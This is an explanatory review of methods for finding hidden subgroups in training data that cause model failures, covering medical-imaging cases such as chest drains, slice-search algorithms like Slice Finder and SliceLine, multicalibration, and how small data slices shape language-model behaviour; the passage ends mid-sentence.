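# Automated auditing of training data for hidden subgroups that cause unwanted model behavior

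## What a hidden subgroup is and how it can shape a model

Developers train a machine-learning model on examples, such as X-rays paired with diagnoses or questions paired with good answers, and usually judge the model by its average score. A subgroup, or slice, is a set of examples that share an attribute. X-rays that show a chest drain are one subgroup, and questions in very formal English are another. A subgroup is hidden when no label or metadata field records the shared attribute. A model may perform badly on a hidden subgroup with almost no effect on its average score, and it may also learn behavior from the subgroup that the developers did not intend. Automated auditing looks for these subgroups with algorithms, because modern training sets are too large for people to read.

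### Why an average can look fine

Suppose a test set has 1,000 cases, and a model gets 97% of the 900 ordinary cases right (873 cases) and 60% of the other 100 (60 cases). Its overall accuracy is 933 out of 1,000, or 93.3%, which looks good. In general, a group that makes up a share *p* of the test set, with accuracy *d* points lower than elsewhere, lowers overall accuracy by *p* × *d* points, which here is 0.1 × 37 = 3.7 points. A group one-tenth the size with the same gap would lower it by about 0.4 points, less than the sampling error of a test this size.

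A labelled class can contain unrecorded subgroups on which a model performs very differently. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) calls this problem hidden stratification. A "lung cancer" label, for example, covers several kinds of tumour that look different on a scan. The paper examined a model that detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures. A radiologist sorted the fractures by type, and the detection rate on the 38 subtle ones was only 90.0%.

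Hospitals record some attributes, such as age and sex, and developers can compare accuracy across them. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this check misses failures tied to properties of the image signal that clinical records leave out. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) makes a similar point about technical and anatomical differences between patients' images, which often do not correspond to the available metadata.

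Not every set of badly handled examples is an interesting subgroup, though. Collect all of a model's errors into one set and its accuracy on that set is zero, whatever the model. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, note that finding the worst group with no group information at all is for this reason unsolvable in theory. What rescues the problem in practice is a demand for coherence, meaning that the members of a group share one concept that a person can recognise. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, accordingly ask for two things: the group must be coherent, and the model must do worse on it by some margin. If *S* = 1 marks membership of the group and ℓ is a performance measure such as accuracy, the second condition is

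$$\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid S=1] < \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid S=0] - \epsilon$$

where the auditor chooses the margin ε to suit the application. For the classifiers they trained, Eyuboglu and colleagues set it at 10 points of accuracy.

### Spurious correlations and internal representations

Many subgroup failures come from a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and a label or behavior that holds in the training data but that the developer did not mean to teach. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset to produce one. They pasted photographs of birds onto landscapes so that waterbirds mostly appeared over water and landbirds mostly over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A model can score well on this data by relying on the background, but it misclassifies a duck in a forest.

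To search for unlabelled groups, an algorithm needs a way to tell which examples are alike. It usually uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes to represent examples, placing similar examples close together. Clusters of embeddings become candidate subgroups, but which examples count as similar depends on the network. Training pushes a classifier to discard variation that is irrelevant to its task, so images from a badly calibrated scanner, for example, may not form their own cluster even if the model makes more mistakes on them.

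For a finer-grained view, an auditor can use a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to reconstruct a model's internal activity by combining a few directions from a large set for each input. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) describes the result as a sparse set of interpretable features. Each feature is one of the directions, and it often matches a recognisable concept, such as flattery or a numbered list. The auditor can then compare how often each concept appears in different parts of a dataset.

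### The stages of language-model training

A classifier usually learns from one labelled dataset, while a language model is trained in several stages, each with its own kind of data. An unwanted subgroup can enter at any stage. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute published the data for every stage.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by a shorter round of 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and other skills, and then by training on long documents. The result can continue a text but is not yet an assistant. Post-training turns it into one:

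- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** uses demonstrations. The model learns to imitate a written response to each prompt.
- **Preference training** uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.
- **Reinforcement learning** uses responses that the model itself generates. A scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes similar responses more likely. For the open model Tülu 3, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, gave a reward only when a program could confirm that the answer was correct.

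Auditors use "post-training data" to mean the demonstrations and preference pairs. This data is small compared with pretraining data but still a lot for a person to read. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, used 2.1 million demonstrations and 150,000 preference pairs. At one minute each, the demonstrations alone would take a full-time reader more than 17 years. In reinforcement learning, an auditor can inspect the prompts and the scoring rule in advance but not the responses, because the model generates them during training.

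A short formula shows how an unintended pattern gets in. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from a standard result about training that maximises a reward while penalising drift from the original model. If π₀(y|x) is the original model's probability of giving response *y* to prompt *x*, the ideal trained model is

$$\pi_*(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

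where *r* is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.5, a response whose reward is one unit higher than a rival's becomes about 7.4 times as likely, relative to that rival, as it was before training. The reward is a single number, but it bundles many properties together. Suppose people preferred accurate answers and the accurate answers in the dataset also tended to be the ones with headings. Then part of the reward attaches to headings, and training boosts headings along with accuracy. Bhalla and colleagues write the reward as a sum of separate terms, one per concept, which assumes that the concepts are statistically independent. Real preferences are messier, but the sum makes clear why the preference labels alone cannot separate the intended property from its companion.

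### The group that fails and the group that causes the failure

People easily confuse which group a model fails on with which group in the training data caused a behavior. Answering these two questions requires different data, and the answers often differ.

Researchers usually look for the failing group in held-out data, labelled examples the model did not see in training. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* that deep networks fit their training data nearly perfectly, so the few mistakes left there reveal little about how the model will do on new cases. Sagawa and colleagues measured how much performance can differ between training and held-out data. Besides the bird images, they trained models to recognise hair color in photographs of celebrities (CelebA) and to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither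 (MultiNLI).

| Dataset | Average accuracy, test data | Worst group, training data | Worst group, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird images | 97.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 99.9% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 99.9% | 65.7% |

An auditor who looked only at training errors would have found almost nothing wrong with any of these models.

Held-out examples, however, cannot have caused a model's failures, because the model never trained on them. The failing group's counterpart in the training set, or the lack of one, may not be the cause either. Jain and colleagues show this with a version of CelebA in which the task is to label a face "young" or "old", and in which young women and old men outnumber old women and young men by four to one. Accuracy on the worst group was 56.7%. They estimated the effect of individual training examples on the failures and found that some of the most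 harmful came from particular kinds of majority example, such as "young" people with gray hair and "old" people with bushy eyebrows. Many of these were mislabelled, so the problem was not only that the minority groups were too small. When Jain and colleagues removed the five most harmful subpopulations and retrained the model, worst-group accuracy rose to 68.4%.

The retraining makes this good evidence about cause, and it also shows that the five groups account for only part of the problem. Dropping individually selected harmful examples, instead of whole subpopulations, brought worst-group accuracy to 75.6%.

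With language models, the group that fails and the group that causes the failure can be entirely different. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced one odd behavior of Tülu 3 to about 250 demonstrations that correct a false claim about an invention, for example by explaining that James Watt did not invent the airplane. The trained model also denied true claims in the same format, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Training on questions with a false premise thus caused failures on questions with a true one. A search of the training data for wrong answers would have missed all of these demonstrations, because their answers are correct.

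Sometimes no group of training examples causes the failure, because the problem is missing data. *FailureAtlas* (2025), a study of text-to-image models, checks for this in a separate step after finding a failure. It measures how often the relevant objects and attributes occur in the training set and classes the failure as caused by scarcity if they fall below a threshold. The paper treats the result as indicative only, since adding more such images may not fully fix the problem.

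### How a subgroup can drive behavior

The most familiar reason a model does poorly on a subgroup is that the subgroup is rare. The model sees few examples of it in training, and errors on those examples add little to the training loss. In the hip-fracture data, cervical fractures made up 13% of cases, and the model found 91.1% of them, compared with 98.1% overall. But rare subgroups are not always harder to detect. In a second dataset, of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", images with metal hardware made up only 11% of the abnormal class but were the easiest abnormality to detect, because metal shows up clearly on an X-ray.

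Poor labels can hurt a model's performance even on a large subgroup. Degenerative joint disease made up 43% of the abnormal class in that dataset, but the original labels marked only 60% of such cases as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues scored the model by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that it ranks a random abnormal image above a random normal one. The score was 0.76 for degenerative disease and 0.91 for abnormalities overall. Degenerative disease is also visually subtle, and the 90.0% detection rate for subtle fractures suggests that subtle distinguishing features cause failures on their own. The experiment does not show how much of the 0.15 gap comes from the labels and how much from the images.

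A group may instead carry a spurious cue, such as the backgrounds in the bird images. Another example is the chest drain, a treatment for collapsed lung that a model can mistake for a sign of the disease. In these cases, the group from which the model learns the shortcut is typically large, and the model performs well on it. The failures appear on examples where the cue is absent or suggests the wrong label.

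In the remaining route, which matters most for language models, a group of examples demonstrates a habit that then spreads to prompts where nobody wanted it. Murray and colleagues found that 220 prompts about Tülu 3's own identity, in a dataset of 940,000, were enough to make the model sometimes claim that other companies' models also came from the Allen Institute. A reward can spread a habit too, without written demonstrations. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a reward meant for one optional personality spread goblin metaphors to other conversations.

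Bhalla and colleagues produced the effect with a planted subgroup, one that researchers add to the data on purpose so that they know the right answer. They rewrote the responses to 5% of prompts in a fine-tuning dataset to display a trait such as cheerfulness or overconfidence, and added preference pairs favoring the trait for 5% of the prompts in a preference dataset. This was enough to induce each of the five traits they tried in an 8-billion-parameter model, although how often a trait appeared depended on the test prompts.

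### Three kinds of audit

An auditor can intervene before training by reading the data. In a preference dataset, for instance, Bhalla and colleagues compare preferred with rejected responses and test which sparse autoencoder features differ significantly between them. Each feature that differs is a guess about what the model will learn. Developers can then change the data before paying for the training run. However, a pattern in the data may have no effect on the model's behavior, and auditors can't check for one until a model has been trained on the data.

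Examining a model's errors after training avoids that problem, because the failures are real. A slice discovery method takes a trained model and a labelled dataset and returns groups on which the model does badly. This requires knowing what counts as an error, which is straightforward when the task is to detect a fracture. It is much harder for a chatbot's answer, because there may be no single correct response and someone has to write down what a bad one looks like. Because the method works on held-out data, it finds failing groups but doesn't identify the cause.

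The third kind of audit starts from a behavior someone has already noticed and traces it back to the data. Jain and colleagues did this for the age classifier using data attribution, which estimates which training examples are responsible for a behavior. Murray and colleagues instead searched the training responses for ones resembling the unwanted behavior, then looked for what the prompts for those responses had in common. Tracing addresses the causal question directly, but it cannot find a behavior that nobody has noticed.

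The most direct way to test any suspect group is to remove or alter it, retrain the model and see whether the behavior changes. Retraining a small image classifier takes little compute. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues report about nine days of post-training, including repeated runs to choose settings, on a project with a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. If an audit finds a hundred suspect groups, developers can therefore test only a few, and choosing which ones is hard.

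## Searching recorded attributes for groups where a model fails, 2017–2021

Searching for groups where a model fails is simplest when the dataset is a table with a column for each attribute, such as age, region or occupation. Each candidate group is then a readable combination of values, such as men in Germany aged 20 to 30. The search is still difficult because there are so many combinations.

### Slice Finder

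Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, built Slice Finder, a tool that searches recorded attributes for groups where a model fails. One test case was a model that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They measured its mistakes by log loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the correct answer. The average loss was 0.35 across 30,000 people, but 0.56 for the 400 or so with doctorates.

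Slice Finder first cuts numerical columns into ranges, so that every attribute has a limited set of values. The possible groups then form a lattice, a hierarchy in which each step down adds one condition: "married" sits above "married and aged 20 to 30". The search begins with the single-condition groups and works down one level at a time. For each group *S* it compares the losses with those of everyone else, *S′*, and computes an effect size:

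$$\phi = \sqrt{2}\,\frac{\psi_S - \psi_{S'}}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_{S'}^2}}$$

Here ψ is the average loss and σ² is the variance of the individual losses, so an effect size of 1 means the averages are about one standard deviation apart. The user sets a threshold for the effect size. Chung and colleagues often used 0.4, between the conventional values for a small effect (0.2) and a medium one (0.5).

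Slice Finder then uses Welch's t-test to check the groups above the threshold for statistical significance, largest first. The test estimates how often chance would produce such a gap if the group were really no worse than the rest. Both checks are necessary because a trivial gap can be statistically significant in a group of 14,000 people, and a huge gap can be due to chance in a group of seven.

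Slice Finder reports any group that passes both checks and does not subdivide it, since its subgroups would be smaller and need longer descriptions. It splits the remaining groups by adding another condition, and stops once it has found as many groups as the user asked for.

On the census data, the top finding was married people (14,065 people, effect size 0.58). The next two were husbands and wives, who together are nearly the same people as the first group. The other two in the top five were people with a capital gain of exactly 3,103 (94 people) and exactly 4,386 (67 people). The five findings therefore point to perhaps two underlying problems, one related to marriage and one to capital gains.

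Chung and colleagues also planted weak groups in the data. They chose random combinations of attribute values and flipped each label inside those groups with 50% probability. The lattice search recovered the groups more accurately than a decision tree, which cannot return overlapping groups because it divides the data into separate pieces. Clustering similar examples did much worse than either. But random labels are the worst corruption possible in a two-class task, so the test is weak evidence of how well the search finds milder failures.

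### False alarms from many tests

A search that tests many groups will flag some by chance. Twenty yes/no attributes give 40 single-value groups and 760 two-value groups (190 pairs of attributes, with four combinations each). If the model performs equally well on all 800, an auditor who tests each at the 5% level should expect about 40 to look significantly worse, and that number climbs steeply as the search combines more attributes.

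| Attributes combined | Number of groups | Expected false alarms at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2 |
| 2 | 760 | 38 |
| 3 | 9,120 | 456 |
| 4 | 77,520 | 3,876 |

Because the groups overlap, false alarms tend to come in clumps, but the expected number is the same.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 800 tests, a group then needs a p-value below about 0.00006, and the auditor will miss many real but moderate problems. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups instead of the chance of any false alarm. Both need the number of tests in advance, which is a problem for a search that decides what to test as it goes.

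Chung and colleagues therefore used alpha-investing. The search starts with an allowance for false positives. Each test uses some of it, and each significant result adds some back. Slice Finder risks the whole remaining allowance on each test, on the assumption that the large groups it tests first are most likely to be real problems. If that assumption is wrong, little or nothing remains for later tests.

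Another option is to correct for the search as a whole. *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (2016) describes a scan for the subgroup whose outcomes depart most from a model's predictions, and a parametric bootstrap for judging the result. In such a bootstrap, the auditor simulates many datasets in which the predictions are correct, repeats the search on each, and checks whether the real worst group stands out from the worst groups found in the simulated data.

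### SliceLine

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, objected that Slice Finder's rule against subdividing a flagged group can hide the worst failures. Once it has flagged married people, it will never report a smaller group of married people on whom the model is nearly always wrong. It also stops early, so the user cannot be sure that the groups it returns are the worst ones. SliceLine instead gives every group a score and finds the highest-scoring groups exactly:

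$$\text{score} = \alpha\left(\frac{\bar{e}_S}{\bar{e}} - 1\right) - (1-\alpha)\left(\frac{n}{|S|} - 1\right)$$

The first term compares the group's error rate with the overall error rate, and the second penalizes small groups, where *n* is the number of rows in the dataset and |*S*| the number in the group. The user balances the two terms with α. In a dataset of 10,000 rows with an overall error rate of 10%, and with α = 0.95 (the value in most of the experiments), a group of 500 rows with a 40% error rate scores 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 19 = 1.9. At the same error rate, a group of 250 scores 0.9 and a group of 100 scores −2.1. SliceLine reports only groups with positive scores, so it would omit the group of 100.

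SliceLine avoids scoring every combination of groups by first calculating the highest score each could have. A combination cannot have more members or more total errors than any group it combines, though its error *rate* can be higher. Suppose group A has 300 members and 20 errors, and group B has 400 members and 60 errors. Their overlap has at most 300 members and 20 errors. It also needs at least 100 members, because by default SliceLine ignores groups smaller than 1% of the data. With all 20 errors, an overlap of 100 members would have twice the average error rate but score −4.0. An overlap of 300 would score −1.9, and sizes in between would score in between. Since no possible overlap scores above zero, SliceLine discards this combination and every narrower group inside it without counting their members or errors in the data. It also discards a combination whose highest possible score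 is no higher than the scores of the groups currently on its list to report.

How much computation SliceLine avoids by skipping small groups depends on the data. One day of the Criteo advertising dataset has 192 million rows and 75.6 million distinct attribute values, but only 209 of those values appeared in enough rows to meet the minimum group size. SliceLine then searched combinations of up to six attributes in under 45 minutes on a small cluster. On datasets with strongly correlated columns, where even long combinations can cover many rows, Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four attributes. Zoepffel, Dionysio and Boehm later introduced an incremental version of SliceLine for data and models that keep changing.

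SliceLine's minimum group size makes the search fast but also causes it to miss smaller groups. The 220 identity prompts that led Tülu 3 to misattribute other companies' models made up about 0.02% of their dataset, far below the default minimum, so SliceLine would have skipped them even if a column had marked them.

SliceLine does not correct for multiple tests. Sagadeeva and Boehm argued that large minimum group sizes and manual inspection make false discoveries unlikely. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, give some reason to doubt this, at least for small samples. They tested the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 on 150 questions from the public benchmark MuSiQue and 115 from LongBench v2. SliceLine returned groups with high error rates on both benchmarks. But when they tested a fixed list of recorded properties, such as question length, none was statistically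 significant on either benchmark, even at the 5% level without correction for multiple tests. Some group will always rank highest, so a high-scoring group needs to be tested on fresh data before it is treated as a real weakness.

The null result is not strong evidence that the model has no groups where it fails unusually often. In simulations with samples of this size, the gap in error rates had to reach roughly 36 percentage points on the MuSiQue setup and 46 on LongBench v2 before Repantis and colleagues' procedure detected a planted weakness about 80% of the time.

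### Why no search is fast on all data

Checking attributes one at a time is quick, but it can miss even extreme differences. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that accepts all black men and white women and no one else, in a population where race and gender are independent and evenly split. It accepts half of each gender and half of each race, but no black women.

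Checking the pairs would expose this case, but *d* yes/no attributes have at least 2^*d* combinations. Kearns and colleagues point out that the main obstacle is computing time rather than data, since the sample needed to estimate all those rates accurately grows only in proportion to *d*. They proved that finding a badly treated group in a rich class of groups is computationally equivalent to a known problem, weak agnostic learning.

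In weak agnostic learning, an algorithm receives labelled examples and a class of simple yes/no rules. If some rule in the class predicts the labels noticeably better than a coin flip, the algorithm must find a rule that also beats a coin flip, though perhaps by a smaller margin. The learning is "agnostic" because no rule has to fit the labels perfectly, and "weak" because a small advantage is enough.

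The link between the two problems comes from treating the classifier's own decisions as the labels. Suppose the classifier accepts half of all people, and a group with share *a* of the population has an acceptance rate *b* higher. Now predict "accepted" for everyone in the group and "rejected" for everyone else. A little algebra shows that this prediction is right with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + 2ab$$

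Suppose a classifier accepts half of all people but 65% of a group that makes up 20% of the population. Predicting that it accepts everyone in the group and rejects everyone else is right 56% of the time, which is better than a coin flip. If the group's acceptance rate is below average, the opposite predictions beat a coin flip. Any large, badly treated group therefore gives a rule that predicts the classifier's decisions better than chance, and the reverse also holds, so an algorithm that finds one can be used to find the other. The same argument covers false positives, where the classifier wrongly says yes, if the auditor keeps only people whose true label is "no".

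Agnostic learning is hard in the worst case even for very simple rules, so auditing is too. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm is guaranteed to find an unfair group in reasonable time on every dataset. This holds both for groups defined by combinations of attribute values, as in Slice Finder, and for linear threshold groups, which contain everyone whose weighted sum of attributes exceeds a cut-off.

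*Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) showed that linear threshold groups are hard to audit even when the attributes follow a normal distribution, so the difficulty is not limited to contrived datasets. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, extended this to groups whose boundary passes through the origin. Each of these groups contains exactly half the population, so the difficulty does not come from small group size. Both results assume that recovering a secret from noisy linear equations, a standard problem in cryptography, is hard.

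Heuristics can still do well on particular datasets. Kearns and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which of 1,994 US communities had high crime rates, using ordinary linear regression as the auditor. A group could be any set of communities defined by a linear threshold on 18 race-related attributes, and training penalised the classifier for each unfair group the auditor found. The classifier's error ranged from about 12% to about 21%, depending on how much unfairness they allowed, compared with 30% for always predicting low crime. At about 21% error, the auditor found no unfair group. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), a follow-up on four datasets, again found that fast heuristics worked, and that classifiers made fair only on single attributes remained substantially unfair to subgroups.

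Anyone can confirm by counting that a group the heuristic finds is unfair, but the heuristic may find no unfair group even when one exists, because regression could not pick it out.

### Multicalibration

A risk score is calibrated if, among people given a 30% risk, about 30% have the outcome. A bank could meet this standard for a disadvantaged community by giving every member the community's average score, which would hurt the members who would have repaid a loan. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed multicalibration, which requires the score to be approximately calibrated on every sufficiently large group in a chosen class, such as all groups that a small decision tree can define. They gave an algorithm that adjusts an existing predictor until it meets this condition, without reducing its accuracy. In the worst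 case, achieving multicalibration is also as hard as weak agnostic learning.

Multicalibration has since been used in production. *MCGrad* (2025) describes a version that does not need the user to list the groups. In live tests, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a standard recalibration method, on 24 of 27 models. In *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (2025), Gollakota, Gopalan and Karan connected multicalibration to the search for errors. They proved that any way of forecasting a model's loss more accurately than the model's own uncertainty estimate reveals a failure of multicalibration, and vice versa.

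In October 2026, Okoroafor proved in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* that for some classes of groups, training a multicalibrated predictor is computationally easier than measuring the multicalibration error of an existing one. The error for a group adds up its deviations over all the values the model predicts. Each deviation can go in either direction, so the exact method tries every combination of directions, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional value. Okoroafor showed that even approximating the error is NP-hard in general. A regulator who checks a finished model may therefore face a harder computation than the developer who trained it. Swap multicalibration, a stricter measure, avoids this problem because the auditor can choose a different group for each predicted value and handle the values separately.

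### Attributes that nobody recorded

Faster algorithms and more data do not help if the relevant column is missing. In Kearns and colleagues' formal setup, the auditor may not even know that some of the attributes the classifier uses exist. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, likewise say that traditional data slicing is limited by the available features. SliceLine can search a set of images if each one has metadata. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) applies it to attributes such as gender and how much of a person is hidden from view, but someone has to choose those attributes first.

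A recorded attribute sometimes weakly indicates an unrecorded one. Suppose a model misdiagnoses 40% of patients who have a collapsed lung but no chest drain, and 10% of everyone else, and the hospital records each patient's ward but not chest drains. If patients with a collapsed lung and no drain make up 30% of one ward and 8% of the others, the error rates are 19.0% and 12.4%. The auditor sees a 6.6-point gap between wards instead of the 30-point gap between the two kinds of patient, and can't tell that it is related to drains. If such patients are equally common in every recorded group, all the groups have the same error rate and the search finds nothing.

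## Medical images show that the important groups are often unrecorded, 2019–2020

A medical image dataset usually records a diagnosis and perhaps the patient's age and sex, but leaves out most of what a radiologist can see in the image. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding unrecorded groups.

In schema completion, experts decide in advance which subclasses matter and label them in the test set. This fails if the experts leave out an important subclass, and a new treatment can make their list out of date. The method is also expensive. One well-known skin-disease dataset has more than 2,000 diagnostic categories. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon note in *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification* that even these omit important visual differences, such as marks drawn on the skin.

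In error auditing, a person looks through the model's mistakes for a common pattern. The auditor doesn't need a list of subgroups, but has to spot the pattern by eye and can easily overlook a rare group that the model nearly always gets wrong.

In algorithmic measurement, an algorithm first clusters the data, and a person then examines the clusters with high error rates. The method can find a group only if the group's members lie close together in the representation the algorithm uses.

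### Chest drains

Error auditing produced the best-known result. The CXR-14 dataset contains 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions. One is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks between the lung and the chest wall. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a neural network trained on this dataset and noticed that many of the X-rays in which it missed a collapsed lung showed no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. Oakden-Rayner then labelled each test image by whether it showed a drain.

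The network's overall AUC (area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) was 0.87. It was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. When the network predicted a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time if the image showed a drain and 60% if it did not.

Drains appeared in 80% of the positive test cases, so the overall score of 0.87 mostly reflects patients whose doctors had already found and treated the collapsed lung. Detection software is supposed to help untreated patients, for whom the condition can be life-threatening. A hospital that chose the network for its overall score would get much worse performance on these patients.

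The gap may not be entirely due to the drains, because small untreated collapsed lungs are hard to see and radiologists often miss them too. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence for a shortcut in *Slicing Through Bias*. Their models gave higher scores to images with drains even when the patient did not have a collapsed lung. The difficulty of seeing small collapsed lungs cannot explain that result. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) also found that performance fell on both CXR-14 and CheXpert, another large chest X-ray dataset, when the test set excluded images with drains.

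Teaching a model to recognise drains as a separate finding may prevent the problem. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested a commercial system trained to detect 124 findings, including drains. Its AUC for ordinary collapsed lungs was 0.981 overall and 0.986 in patients without drains. Of the four subgroups tested, the system did worst on patients who were not upright (0.968), and body position was the only one of the four attributes missing from the 124 findings. However, collapsed lungs are harder to see in patients who are lying down, which could also explain the lower AUC. The system's maker funded the study and employed most of the researchers, and the test images came from the same population as the training images.

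Public datasets still lack the labels this remedy needs. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) and *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) both had to train a drain detector to label most of their images. Such labels can be unreliable. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) inspected five images that a detector had processed and found drains in three that it had labelled "no drain". They measured a much smaller gap in a newer model, with an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, but labelling errors may distort the comparison. The size of the subgroup is also uncertain. In the CXR-14 annotations that Olesen and colleagues used, fewer than half of the collapsed lungs had a drain, compared with Oakden-Rayner's 80%.

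### Fractures, bone X-rays and a controlled test

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used schema completion to examine a hip fracture model with an AUC of 0.994. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the cases but roughly a third of the fractures the model missed (about four out of 12). With so few misses, the miss rate for subtle fractures is uncertain, although its difference from the overall rate was statistically significant.

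At its chosen threshold, the model detected a significantly smaller share of subtle fractures than of fractures overall. Its AUC for subtle fractures was not significantly different from its overall AUC, so an auditor who compared only AUCs would have missed the group. AUC summarises performance over every possible threshold for calling an image positive, while a hospital uses only one.

The second test of schema completion used MURA, the dataset of bone and joint X-rays. The model detected metal hardware (AUC 0.98) better than fractures, although hardware was rarer and its labels were less accurate (85% correctly marked abnormal, compared with 92% for fractures). A feature's visibility can therefore affect detection more than how often it appears or how accurately people label it.

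Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubted that the model's weakness on degenerative joint disease would harm patients, because the disease is rarely urgent or unexpected. They suggested that radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports, which would also explain why that group was poorly labeled. A large performance gap can therefore matter less than a small one, and ranking groups by error rate doesn't account for the medical consequences of the errors.

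Medical datasets make it hard to separate the effects of rarity, label quality and visual difficulty. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test on CIFAR-100, which has 60,000 small photographs in 20 broad classes, each made up of five narrower ones. They trained a network on the broad labels only. In some broad classes, its accuracy on the worst narrow class was more than 30 percentage points lower than on the broad class as a whole. When they shuffled the narrow labels at random, the variance in accuracy between narrow classes fell by 66% on average, so most of the differences were not due to chance.

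They then removed 75% of the dolphin images from the training data. Accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, but accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%. In another run, they mislabeled 25% of the mountain images, and accuracy on mountains fell from 90% to 73%. Since they changed one thing at a time, these runs are good evidence that rarity and bad labels can each cause a hidden failure.

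### What k-means clustering found

To automate the search, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means, an algorithm that divides examples into *k* clusters around central points. For each broad class, the procedure was:

1. Take the network's internal features for every test image in the class, from just before it turns them into probabilities.
2. Cluster the images four times, with *k* set to 2, 3, 4 and 5.
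3. For each *k*, consider only clusters of more than 100 images and choose the two whose error rates differ most.
4. Of these four pairs, return the one whose centers are farthest apart.

If the method works, a hidden subgroup that affects performance should be much more common in one cluster of the pair than in the other.

| Class | Hidden subgroup | Share of high-error cluster | Share of low-error cluster | Share of whole class |
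|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | Chest drain | 17% | 84% | 80% |
| Carnivores | Bears | 36% | 6% | 20% |
| Outdoor scenes | Forests | 36% | 8% | 20% |
| Household objects | Lamps | 28% | 12% | 20% |
| Abnormal bone X-ray | Metal hardware | 29% | 26% | 11% |
| Abnormal bone X-ray | Degenerative disease | 12% | 8% | 43% |

The difference in drains is large enough that a radiologist comparing the two clusters would probably notice it. On MURA, the method barely separated the subgroups. Hardware was slightly more common in the high-error cluster, even though it was the easiest abnormality to detect. Degenerative disease made up 43% of the class but no more than 12% of either cluster, so most of those images were presumably in clusters that the procedure did not return.

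The difference is probably due to what each network had to represent. A network that uses drains as evidence of a collapsed lung places images with drains close together, while one that only labels images as normal or abnormal has less need to separate arthritis from fractures. Clustering a classifier's own features is therefore better suited to finding shortcuts the classifier relies on than distinctions it does not use. Later methods such as GEORGE and Domino use more flexible clustering, and Domino takes its embeddings from a separate network.

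### Explaining a gap between men and women

Slice discovery can also help explain a performance gap already found between recorded groups. Earlier studies had found that chest X-ray models performed differently on men and women, even after training on equal numbers of each. Olesen and colleagues clustered the classifier's features separately for patients with and without the disease. They ranked the clusters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label (0 or 1), and compared the best clusters with the worst.

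For collapsed lung, the comparison pointed to chest drains. In CheXpert, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women without a collapsed lung had a drain, so a model that relies on drains is more likely to raise a false alarm for men. The AUC differed significantly between the sexes on the original test data, but not after Olesen and colleagues made drains equally common in both sexes, which suggests that drains explain much of the gap.

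The same method led to a shortcut that nobody had reported before. For atelectasis, a loss of air in part of the lung, Olesen and colleagues looked at images from the best and worst clusters and suspected the cables of heart monitors. They labelled 100 images from each cluster to check:

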